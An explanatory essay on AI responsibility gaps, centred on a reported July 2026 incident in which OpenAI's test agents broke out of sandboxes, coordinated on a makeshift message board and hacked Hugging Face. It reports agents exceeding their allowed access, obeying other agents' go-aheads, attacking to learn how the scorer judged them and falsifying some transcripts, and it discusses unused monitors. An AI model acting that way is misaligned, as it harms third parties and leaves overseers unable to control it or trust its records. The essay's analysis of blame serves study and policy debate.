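# When an AI Acts on Its Own: Responsibility Gaps and Which Institution Fills Them

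## The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents and the kinds of responsibility it raised

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to write software, search the web and operate computer systems. When an agent does harm that nobody ordered, it is hard to say who is to blame, because blameworthiness (deserving moral blame) usually requires that a person controlled the act and knew what they were doing. Philosophers call a harm a responsibility gap when someone should be responsible for it but nobody meets these conditions.

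Philosophers disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist. Some hold that nobody deserves blame when a machine acts in ways its makers neither intended nor foresaw, while others hold that people and companies still do. Lawyers and policy researchers debate who gains authority after an incident with no obvious culprit. The company that built the system could gain it if "the AI did it" works as a defence. Technical regulators and the public bodies that test advanced models could also gain it, as could national-security agencies.

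An incident in July 2026 gave these disputes a shared example. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform distributes AI models and datasets to millions of software developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this.

### Six weeks of warnings

The break-in grew out of a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in software. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters that stop its public products from hacking. It relied on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep each agent off the internet and away from the other agents.

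OpenAI's technical report of August 26, 2026 gives a chronology that begins well before July. Around May 26, an internal team noticed that an agent was exchanging messages through a shared software service, which agents had turned into a makeshift message board, and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. According to *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), the team took no action to shut anything down.

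On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

The agents overloaded the service, and it crashed late on July 4. Responders investigated on July 5 and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service with some of the weak points closed, and reported the flaw to the software's maker on July 6. It resumed its cyber tests on July 7.

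OpenAI wrote that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know at that time about the message board or see why the communication between agents mattered. But responders had identified the board on June 27, eight days before the July 5 investigation. One of the harder questions in the affair is whether a company "knew" something that some of its responders had found but that had not reached the people running the response.

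### The attack

By July 8 agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board. Many of them faced tasks that were probably impossible. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's companion post to the technical report, states that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Stuck agents looked for help elsewhere and inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. On Saturday, July 11, they entered its production systems.

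Over that weekend and into Monday, the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, collected passwords and keys, and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face later published a timeline, and *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces its summary. According to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the test.

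Hugging Face believed the attack was meant to steal the answers. Researchers who later read the agents' transcripts concluded that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer would judge them. The agents feared that the scorer would check whether they had solved the task honestly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved any score.

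### Counts and dates

The best counts of the agents involved come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, spent six days at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

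These counts are estimates. METR worked from data that OpenAI supplied and delegated much of the reading to AI tools that it called "often-unreliable". Nguyen and colleagues attach the counts to the June 27 alert, but METR's figures cover July 8 to 13.

The primary accounts also give different dates, mostly because the organisations were timing different things. METR dates the start of the ExploitGym runs to July 7 in a footnote and to July 8 in its main text. Time zones may fully explain this discrepancy. OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7, and its log records an agent on an outside website at 00:06 on July 8 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which was still the afternoon of July 7 in San Francisco. Greenblatt (2026) gives the period that OpenAI set for the inquiry as July 7 to 13, whereas METR gives June 26 to July 13. The longer period includes the earlier trouble, though nearly all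 the transcripts that the researchers read date from July 7 or later.

Hugging Face's forensic log covers about 17,600 actions from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. METR puts the start of the attack at July 11. The log begins earlier because Hugging Face's investigators recovered records from an outside machine that the agents had taken over as a base, and the agents did not enter Hugging Face itself for the first two days. OpenAI records the first confirmed leak of data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on July 11. The log ends about 58 hours later, which agrees with the "roughly two and a half days" inside its infrastructure that Hugging Face reported in a passage skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

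The end of the attack is less clear. METR says it wound down on July 12, when many agents' runs terminated. OpenAI's log shows some agents still copying Hugging Face's source code after midnight on July 13, though most had stopped by then.

### Five days without an owner

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole operation to an autonomous agent system. The company could not tell whether the agents ran on a commercial model whose safeguards someone had defeated or on a model that anyone can download. It reported the matter to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the incident had affected its data.

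On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring tool raised a separate alarm about unusual use of credentials inside the company's own network, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Willison's favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) is that this exchange was how OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had driven the attack.

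For five days, the public knew about the attack but not whose system had carried it out. The two companies knew from July 20. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* treats Hugging Face's July 16 account as the victim's view, to which OpenAI added the missing part five days later. That part was attribution, which means establishing which system caused an incident and whose it was. Investigators do this with logs, credentials and network addresses. The evidence here was unusually good, because Hugging Face had found OpenAI's network name during its investigation and OpenAI had found Hugging Face's keys in its own files.

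Attribution can also be more or less specific. OpenAI's admission on July 21 identified the company. OpenAI also traced most of the activity to a research model that it never meant to release and a smaller share to its GPT-5.6 Sol model. Neither step identified a person or a decision, and OpenAI's report describes the people involved only by function, as an internal team, responders, on-call staff and leaders.

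OpenAI took until the end of July to shut everything down. It had blocked ExploitGym by July 20 and reported all work on the research model's family shut down by July 23. It stopped training and running the model on July 25, then found and shut down one more version from the same family on July 29. Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days from the first observation in May to that last shutdown.

Once the public knew who owned the agents, the argument moved to fault. On August 3 Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He also asked readers to imagine the same attack by a Chinese company's model, which he thought would have been an international crisis. The agents' conduct would be the same, but a different institution would take charge. Identifying the owner therefore affects who has authority over the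 case, even though it does not establish who is to blame.

### Other incidents in 2026

Developers' tests also reached outsiders other than Hugging Face that year. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, had found break-ins by its own models. The list for OpenAI is longer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on November 16, and his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contains allegations about several more targets.

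| Whose agents | What happened | How the owner came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April; a malicious software package ran on 15 systems | Anthropic's disclosure of July 30 |
| OpenAI | On May 26 agents set up a relay on Hugging Face with login tokens that users had left exposed | OpenAI's investigation after the July attack |
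| OpenAI | On July 19 agents gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI | OpenAI's monitoring tool |
| OpenAI | Agents attacked or entered code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information | OpenAI and third parties, as the California Attorney General alleges |

In every case with a public discovery date, the developer either caught its own agents or later found the traces in its own records. The total number of incidents remains uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues count at least a dozen further incidents involving OpenAI that outside researchers or the companies have disclosed. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Both numbers could be right, because an agent can get out of control without accessing an outsider's computer.

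### Two descriptions of one event

In its August post, OpenAI called the incident a warning shot and wrote that highly capable agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". The California Attorney General alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports both statements.

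OpenAI's phrase and the attorney general's can both be true. OpenAI's phrase is about orders, and nobody has produced evidence against it. Many of the instructions that agents followed came from other agents. METR estimates that a single coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. OpenAI quotes the reasoning of an agent that had classed an action against Hugging Face as unauthorised and outside its task, but took it after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. The attorney general's phrase is about foresight. People can foresee something, or fail to foresee something they should have, without ordering it.

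OpenAI's own chronology supports the attorney general's side on whether the attack was foreseeable. By July 7 the company had seen unauthorised internet access, a message board between agents that should have been isolated, and an administrator-level compromise of an internal service. OpenAI was also already using automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning on many of its training runs. It did not use them on these tests, where they would probably have caught the agents. OpenAI wrote that the version in use by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

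In OpenAI's defence, the agents regained internet access through previously unknown flaws after responders had closed the earlier route. OpenAI also described the event as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and a first case is hard to predict in detail. Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack depends on how specific the prediction has to be. On July 7, it was reasonable to expect that agents would escape their confinement again. It was much less obvious that hundreds of them would jointly break into another company, even though agents had used Hugging Face accounts in May. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew of that episode before July.

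OpenAI's technical report of August 26 says that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response. The companion post, published the same day, says they "should have triggered" one. That wording goes beyond a claim about cause and concedes that somebody had a duty. In the post, OpenAI also admits that weaknesses in how it escalated warnings contributed to the incident.

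### Causal, role, legal and moral responsibility

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "responsible", which has several senses. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing four of them. It starts from the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", where the actor can be an AI system, an individual human or an institution.

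Causal responsibility is the broadest sense. An actor has it by being a cause of the occurrence, even if there were other, more important causes. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, in which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. This means that it belongs to a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. By this test, the July attack had many causes, including the agents' actions and OpenAI's decision to resume the tests on July 7, without which those runs would not have happened. Flaws in the software that OpenAI hosted and in Hugging Face's own systems were also causes, as were the Hugging Face users who had left their login tokens in public view. Nobody would blame all of these parties equally, so identifying the causes does not establish who was at fault.

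Role responsibility covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position. The staff on call on June 27 and the leaders who received the July 5 alert all had such roles. For Porter and colleagues, a fair role has to be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the holder's other duties. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The promise of clearer rules implies that the earlier ones were unclear, which counts in favour of the person who advised letting the June run continue and against whoever was supposed to have written the rules.

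Legal responsibility, or liability, means that the law can punish an actor or make it pay or stop what it is doing. An actor can be liable without being blameworthy. Under strict liability, for example, a defendant is liable for the harm even if it was careful. Companies can be liable because the law treats them as persons. Porter and colleagues note that no legal system treats an AI system that way, so the agents cannot be defendants. OpenAI can be a defendant, and California's lawsuit will test on what grounds it could be held liable.

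Porter and colleagues divide moral responsibility into two parts. An actor may be the author of an occurrence, so that it reflects on the actor, and an actor may be open to moral sanction such as blame. They deny both to AI systems because an AI system cannot choose to act differently and so does not act voluntarily. Some of the July agents left the message board and wrote in their reasoning that the hacking was unethical, while others carried on. On Porter and colleagues' view, this difference matters for engineering but is no reason to praise or blame the agents.

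The formula also shows that the two descriptions concern different occurrences. OpenAI's sentence is about the agents' conduct, which no person directed, while the attorney general's is about what people chose to do, in particular testing dangerous models in a weak environment and continuing after warnings. Someone can be morally responsible for the restart of July 7 but not for the theft of Hugging Face's keys on July 11, or for both if the theft was a foreseeable result of the restart. An investigator who starts from the agents' behaviour will find nobody who authored it, while one who starts from the decisions of June 27 and July 7 will immediately find the people who made them, though they may not be blameworthy.

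Whether a company is morally responsible may also depend on whether it can be blameworthy in its own right or only through its members. Porter and colleagues accept that institutions can be morally responsible, but for simplicity they treat this as ultimately reducible to the moral agency of the people inside. Knowledge about the message board was spread across several people at OpenAI. The responders who recognised it on June 27 did not control the restart, so far as the public record shows, and the leaders of the July response did not know about it. If a company is blameworthy only through its members, each member might have an excuse, and the company would then have one too. If a company can be blameworthy in its own right, the scattered knowledge counts against it, because the organisation is responsible for keeping warnings from getting lost.

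### Four gaps and the institutions that could fill them

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argued in 2021 that the responsibility gap is several problems with different sources, some technical and others organisational, legal or social. Drawing on Hart and the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, they distinguish four gaps. They prefer to avoid the phrase "autonomous systems" because disputes about machine autonomy tend to distract from responsibility. The July case illustrates their worry, since the public argument over whether OpenAI's agents went "rogue" has drawn a good deal of attention that might have gone to the June 27 decision.

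A culpability gap opens when nobody can fairly be blamed for a wrongful outcome because nobody had the necessary intention, knowledge or control. This is the original meaning of "responsibility gap". The July attack comes close to being an example if OpenAI's description of it is accurate, but there was no culpability gap if the attorney general is right that the company knew enough to be blamed.

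A moral accountability gap arises when the people who build or use a system cannot explain why it acted as it did, and so cannot properly answer to those it harmed or reflect on their own part. OpenAI did better here than many companies would have, because the agents left written reasoning and OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand transcripts. But some of the record was unreliable, because agents had worked on ways to falsify their own transcripts. METR found small-scale falsification in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it checked.

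A public accountability gap is a similar failure towards citizens. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mainly have in mind public officials who cannot explain or justify decisions that rest on AI. Applying the idea to a private developer stretches it, but only slightly when the developer's tests can damage strangers' systems. In July the public depended largely on what OpenAI chose to publish, and OpenAI decided which period and questions METR would examine. The attorney general complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with material that was already public.

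An active responsibility gap exists when the people who design and run a system lack the awareness, ability or motivation to meet their duties to prevent future harm. Of the four gaps, this one best fits the weeks before the attack. The staff who saw the message board in May and June did not treat it as a danger to people outside the company, and their instructions do not seem to have required them to.

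The pairing of gaps with institutions in the following table is this reference's own and does not come from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci.

| Gap | Institution that would naturally fill it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Courts and prosecutors | They can compel evidence about what particular people knew, and they decide whether it amounts to fault |
| Moral accountability | The developer, with a no-fault investigator | The developer holds the logs; an investigator who does not assign blame can get candid answers |
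| Public accountability | Legislatures, attorneys general and public inquiries | They answer to citizens and can demand disclosure that a company would not volunteer |
| Active responsibility | Technical regulators and safety institutes (public bodies that test advanced AI models) | They can set and check duties before a test begins |

The match between institutions and kinds of responsibility is not exact. Courts can also serve public accountability, because trials force the release of documents. But courts cannot create culpability where there is none. If every individual had a decent excuse, a court can still order compensation, though some people will feel that justice has not been done. Investigators and prosecutors also hinder each other, because staff who fear charges have reason to say little to anyone.

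National-security agencies are not in the table because all four gaps assume a known owner whom someone can question, sue or regulate. Their natural role comes earlier, between July 16 and July 21, when an intruder of unknown origin had been inside a widely used platform and the police had a report that named no suspect. If OpenAI's monitoring tool had not raised an alert on July 19, that period might have lasted much longer.

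## The view that no one deserves the blame

OpenAI wrote that no person directed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. That alone excuses nobody, because people are often to blame for harm they never ordered. An argument for excusing everyone has existed since 2004, when Andreas Matthias of the University of Kassel gave the responsibility gap its name. As Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), saw it, machines that learn from experience will do things for which nobody can justly hold their makers or users responsible. With one premise that later writers supplied, the argument runs:

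1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine lack that control over some of what it does, because experience changes its behaviour in ways they cannot predict.
3. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
4. So nobody deserves blame for some of the harm that learning machines do.

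Matthias defended the first two premises. He set aside the machine's own status because he thought the gap concerned only the humans involved. The philosopher Robert Sparrow and the legal scholar John Danaher later defended the third premise.

### How makers lose control

Matthias started from ordinary machines, where responsibility goes to whoever had control. Someone who uses a machine according to its manual accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible for flaws in the machine's construction. If people burn their house down with a candle, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

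Matthias imagined a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost through taxes or insurance. Blameless accidents are not new, but Matthias claimed that learning machines produce a growing class of them.

He then gave the vehicle a program that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed and uses them to judge the ground ahead. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the technician did not command it to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and correctly written, and that the choice of route depended on pictures the vehicle collected on Mars. Matthias made the same point about a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer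 may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach their minimum, but it cannot predict what the lift will do on a particular afternoon.

On Matthias's account, programmers lost control gradually. Someone who writes every line of a program can find and fix any error in it. The programmer of an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, may not follow the order in which the system applies them, but can still read and correct the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its maker has to test it from the outside. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. If it keeps learning during use, its maker loses still more control, because errors are then necessary for learning rather than defects. Finally, an autonomous agent acts out of its maker's sight, and the maker may hear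 of a fault long after it happens.

Human supervision does not always restore control. A lung-cancer detector for a rural clinic is useful only because the clinic has no pathologist, so no expert there can check its results. Other machines act too fast for anyone to follow. Matthias thought that society could not realistically give up such machines and would have to deal with the gap in its morals and laws. *From coder to creator* (Matthias, 2009) later proposed five criteria under which a machine could bear purely legal responsibility.

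He had already conceded in a footnote to the 2004 article that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. In another footnote he argued that statistical forecasts do not help to settle responsibility, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best is no guarantee against errors. This is the weakest point in his case, because a manufacturer that expects 3 per cent of its lifts to misbehave knows that it is imposing a risk, even if it cannot say which lift will fail or how. Far fewer harms escape blame if blame requires only knowledge of a risk than if it requires foresight of the particular act.

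### Programmer, commander and machine

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. He imagined an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft does this for reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because it malfunctioned or confused its orders. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asked who should face one when an AI does it.

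Sparrow blames the programmers only if they were negligent. If they warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, whoever deploys it accepts that risk. More importantly, a system that learns from its surroundings can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

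Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. This works for long-range artillery, because an officer who gives the order to fire accepts that shells may land off target. Sparrow conceded that it may also work for a weapon whose "autonomy" means only that people cannot always predict what it will do. But if the weapon really selects its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, so an officer who takes the blame is answering for decisions they did not make.

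The remaining candidate for blame is the machine. Sparrow argued that holding someone morally responsible means regarding them as a proper subject of punishment, and that punishment must cause suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages, restrain it or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot's suffering moved people as human suffering does, so that punishing an innocent robot would be a serious wrong. A robot like that would be a moral person, and armies would gain nothing morally by sending it to die instead of a soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges this part of his argument.

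Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children make real decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, yet children do not understand enough to deserve punishment. He expected that autonomous weapons would likewise act too independently for people to be responsible for what they did, but would lack the moral understanding to be responsible themselves. Since he held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, he concluded that using these weapons would be unethical.

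Sparrow's argument was about future machines. He thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery, and he left open how far any machine could be autonomous in the sense his argument requires.

### The retribution gap

Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, and concluded that makers could be neither blameworthy nor liable. The second conclusion does not follow, since liability does not require blame. Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) separated the problem of blame from the problem of liability. A compensation gap arises when a victim cannot recover money, for example because a court requires proof that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury. Lawmakers can close it with strict liability, vicarious liability (which makes employers pay for wrongs that employees commit at work) or a public insurance fund.

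A retribution gap is harder to close. When people suffer harm, they look for a culprit who deserves punishment, and many philosophers think they are right to. Danaher expected robots to cause more harm as they spread, but neither the robots nor their makers would usually deserve punishment for it. People would want retribution but have no proper target for it. A strict believer in retribution could reply that there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepted this point and argued that the problem was the mismatch between what people want and what anyone deserves. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) questions the intuitions behind the demand for retribution.

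Danaher held that people deserve retributive blame for a harm only if they intended it or were reckless or grossly negligent about it. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. The makers of a robot that learns an unexpected behaviour will typically not meet this standard. Where they do deserve some blame, it is slight, because a large team builds the robot and no member controls the final product. Even when the harm is grave, each person may therefore bear only a small share of the blame.

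One way to fill the gap is to treat senior managers like military commanders, who answer for their troops. Danaher cited the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed for his soldiers' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. Such a strict rule punishes people who do not deserve it, but a more lenient one leaves the gap open. Danaher also feared that strict rules would hold back useful robots, and noted that loose networks of developers may have no commander to hold responsible.

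### What happens to institutions when people want a culprit

Danaher identified three possible consequences of the retribution gap, which connect the philosophy of blame to the authority of institutions. He did not say which institutions would gain or lose, but his reasoning implies much about the answer.

Scapegoating is the most direct danger. Courts and prosecutors under public pressure could stretch gross negligence or command responsibility to cover someone who does not deserve punishment. Junior staff are the easiest to blame. In the July case, the obvious candidates would be the on-call staff who advised letting the June run continue, even though their instructions seem to have been unclear. Danaher warned that manufacturers might escape blame they deserve by designing robots to look like fitting culprits. The public may then not notice that the developer deserved the blame.

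People could lose trust in the law if courts refuse to scapegoat anyone. Danaher relied on the legal theorist Paul Robinson and his co-author Robert Kurzban, who hold that most people share fairly fixed intuitions about who deserves punishment. On this view, a legal system that keeps departing from these intuitions loses respect, and some people may take justice into their own hands. Courts would lose authority by applying their own standards correctly. Legislators would then have reason either to loosen those standards, which brings back scapegoating, or to give such cases to bodies that do not need to find a culprit.

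Reformers who reject retribution might welcome the absence of anyone to blame. Critics of Robinson and Kurzban think that intuitions about punishment vary between cultures and can change. If they are right, a series of harms without culprits could weaken people's habit of looking for one and make them more willing to listen to those who want the law to concentrate on reducing harm. Regulators, safety institutes, insurance funds and no-fault investigators would be the natural beneficiaries, because they can act on a finding that a test was unsafe without deciding whether anyone deserves blame.

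Danaher offered these as possibilities in 2016, and the events of 2026 do not yet show which will prevail. When Schneier asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI, he expressed the kind of demand Danaher described. California's lawsuit seeks civil penalties and court orders against the company, so it can succeed even if no individual is guilty. Danaher doubted that such penalties satisfy people. He noted that after the 2008 financial crisis, the public wanted individual bankers to suffer, not just their banks to pay fines.

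### Gaps worth having

Danaher (2022) later questioned whether every responsibility gap is a loss. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* considers choices in which obligations conflict and any decision leaves one of them unmet, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. The doctor may regret her decision for years, and others may blame her even though no option was clearly right.

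People sometimes cope with a choice by handing it to someone else, who then carries the burden. Danaher's example is the moderators who review disturbing posts for Facebook so that its users do not have to see them. Present-day machines do not appear to suffer distress, so giving them the choice could spare everyone. This benefit depends on people accepting the responsibility gap, because the burden returns if they blame whoever handed over the decision.

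Danaher limited this argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to think reliable. He also wanted people to keep making enough hard decisions themselves to stay good at making them. The philosopher Di Nucci objected that a hospital's managers remain responsible for how it shares out resources even if they let a machine decide. Danaher answered that two farmers who take a land dispute to an arbitrator can be blameless for doing so, whatever the arbitrator decides.

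A more practical worry is that companies will use machines to hide their own part in a harm, which Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering. They cite Facebook, which pointed to the complexity of its algorithms when its advertising system facilitated antisemitic adverts. Danaher replied that people should openly settle whether a choice really is tragic before handing it to a machine. If serious harm follows anyway, insurance funds could compensate the victims without making any individual liable. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, had previously argued for closing accountability gaps. The reviewer welcomed Danaher's challenge to that view but observed that he is concerned more with moral than with legal responsibility.

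This defence does not cover the July attack. OpenAI gave its agents hacking exercises rather than a moral dilemma to settle on someone's behalf, and it already had evidence that the agents did not stay in the environments where it put them. People made the hard decision, which was whether to run dangerous tests at all.

### The premises and the July attack

Most people on both sides of the July dispute would accept that blame requires control and knowledge, but they disagree about what someone must have controlled to be blamed. Matthias focused mainly on control over a machine's particular acts, so his conclusion looks much stronger for the agents' break-in than for OpenAI's decision to resume the tests.

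Matthias's claim that makers lose control of learning machines fits much of what happened. Nobody could have predicted the attack from the model's weights. Agents took many of their instructions from other agents, which resembles his point that a programmer hands part of the control to the machine's surroundings. METR found that within four hours the agents had a general method of cheating on the test. Matthias also describes agents that act out of their makers' sight, and OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had entered Hugging Face.

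Other parts of the claim fit less well. Matthias was writing about machines that keep changing their own parameters while in use, whereas a test of this kind ordinarily measures a model without retraining it. Much of what the agents learned during the test was in messages and files that people could also have read. The agents also wrote out their reasoning, which Matthias's neural networks could not do. OpenAI could not see what its agents were doing, partly because it ran the test without safeguards that, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, would have detected the incident as unsafe.

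OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. The alignment failure, in which a model pursued aims its makers did not want, is close to what Matthias described. But people design and maintain security barriers and alarms, and he gave no reason to excuse them when those fail.

The claim that the machine cannot deserve blame has the widest support, although events in 2026 have weakened one of the reasons for it. In 2016 Danaher doubted that AI systems would have anything like beliefs or intentions, partly because the best systems of the time, such as chess programs, did not work as people do. But the July agents wrote down plans, and some wrote that the hacking was wrong. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But a person who knowingly exceeded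 their authority might be reckless even without wanting to cause harm. Sparrow's reason is unaffected, because written reasoning does not show that an agent can suffer. Danaher's doubt that a machine's mental states are real enough for blame also remains.

Whether anyone deserves blame for what happened in July therefore depends mostly on how much the people at OpenAI had reason to expect. If OpenAI was negligent to miss the warnings that Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes, Sparrow's exception for negligent designers applies, and his theory leaves no responsibility gap. Danaher's theory may still leave one, because ordinary negligence falls short of his standard for punishment. Under his theory, OpenAI could owe money and deserve criticism while nobody there deserved to go to prison.

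If careful developers could have foreseen a harm, someone deserves at least some blame for it. Unforeseeable harms are possible, since some of the flaws that the July agents used were previously unknown. But each disclosed incident makes similar ones easier to foresee, and after August 2026 no developer could plausibly say that it had never heard of agents escaping a test together. There would be a clear gap if a developer had tested its barriers, kept its monitors on and followed up every warning, and its agents still harmed a stranger in a way that nobody in the field had thought to guard against.

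## The view that people and companies still deserve the blame

Matthias and Sparrow looked for someone who controlled the machine at the moment it did harm. Most of their critics look instead to the people who earlier decided to build, test or use the machine. Some think those people were wrong to take the risk, while others treat the machine as a subordinate under human command. Other critics blame organisations rather than individuals, or think our ways of blaming people can adapt to machines. A few accept that sometimes nobody deserves blame but think somebody must still answer for the harm.

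### Blame for taking a risk

Suppose a driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment, but few people would say the driver bears no responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (Lauwaert and Oimann, 2025) uses this case to argue that responsibility does not require control over events once they have begun. The paper requires only that the person helped to cause the outcome, was able to weigh the options and decide, and knew the relevant facts. The driver meets these conditions because they knew a seizure was possible and chose to drive anyway.

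Lauwaert and Oimann say the same about a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and about the owner of a self-driving car. Neither can predict when or where the machine will go wrong. But only certain kinds of accident can happen, and anyone can foresee that the car may hit a cyclist or that the weapon may kill civilians. Users who do not know this have failed in their duty to find out, much as a driver who runs a red light cannot plead ignorance of the rule. Lauwaert and Oimann conclude that such users are fair candidates for punishment, but leave open whether they should be punished.

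The philosophers Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer had already argued that the ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover the great majority of supposed gaps. For cases in which nobody seems responsible, Gong (2025) proposes that responsibility should fall mainly on people who voluntarily used their control in a way that left the situation uncontrolled, and who expected to benefit personally. Gong holds that, in theory, every apparent gap involves at least one such person. A company that sells AI models fits this description better than a salaried engineer who ran a test because it was part of the job.

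Too many people meet Lauwaert and Oimann's three conditions. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* discusses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. This driver also helped to cause the harm, chose to drive, and knew that lorries sometimes kill pedestrians, but hardly anyone would want to punish him. The driver with epilepsy seems different because the risk was higher and easier to avoid. If a doctor had confirmed that medication had ended the seizures, most people would judge the two drivers alike.

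Taking a known risk is therefore not enough for blame. The risk must also have been unreasonable, given how likely and how bad the harm was, what the activity was for, and how easily the person could have made it safer. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer's version is stronger because negligence and recklessness already include this test. But under the same test, a developer who took every reasonable precaution is not to blame even if the system does harm. Lauwaert and Oimann similarly concede that a responsibility gap may exist when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

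### The decision to resume the tests

OpenAI arguably took an unreasonable risk when it resumed its cyber tests on July 7. It had already seen agents escape onto the internet and take over an internal service, so it had reason to foresee that an agent trying to hack its way through a test might hack somebody outside it. Lauwaert and Oimann hold that foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, so it would matter little that nobody predicted the particular software flaws or the cooperation of hundreds of agents.

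OpenAI could also have taken precautions with little effort, since it already had automated monitors that it did not use on these tests. A developer needs to test what its most dangerous models can do, but these tests did not have to run unmonitored. The restart was a human choice, and an article on AIhub, a website about AI research, warns that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from such choices about training, permissions and deployment.

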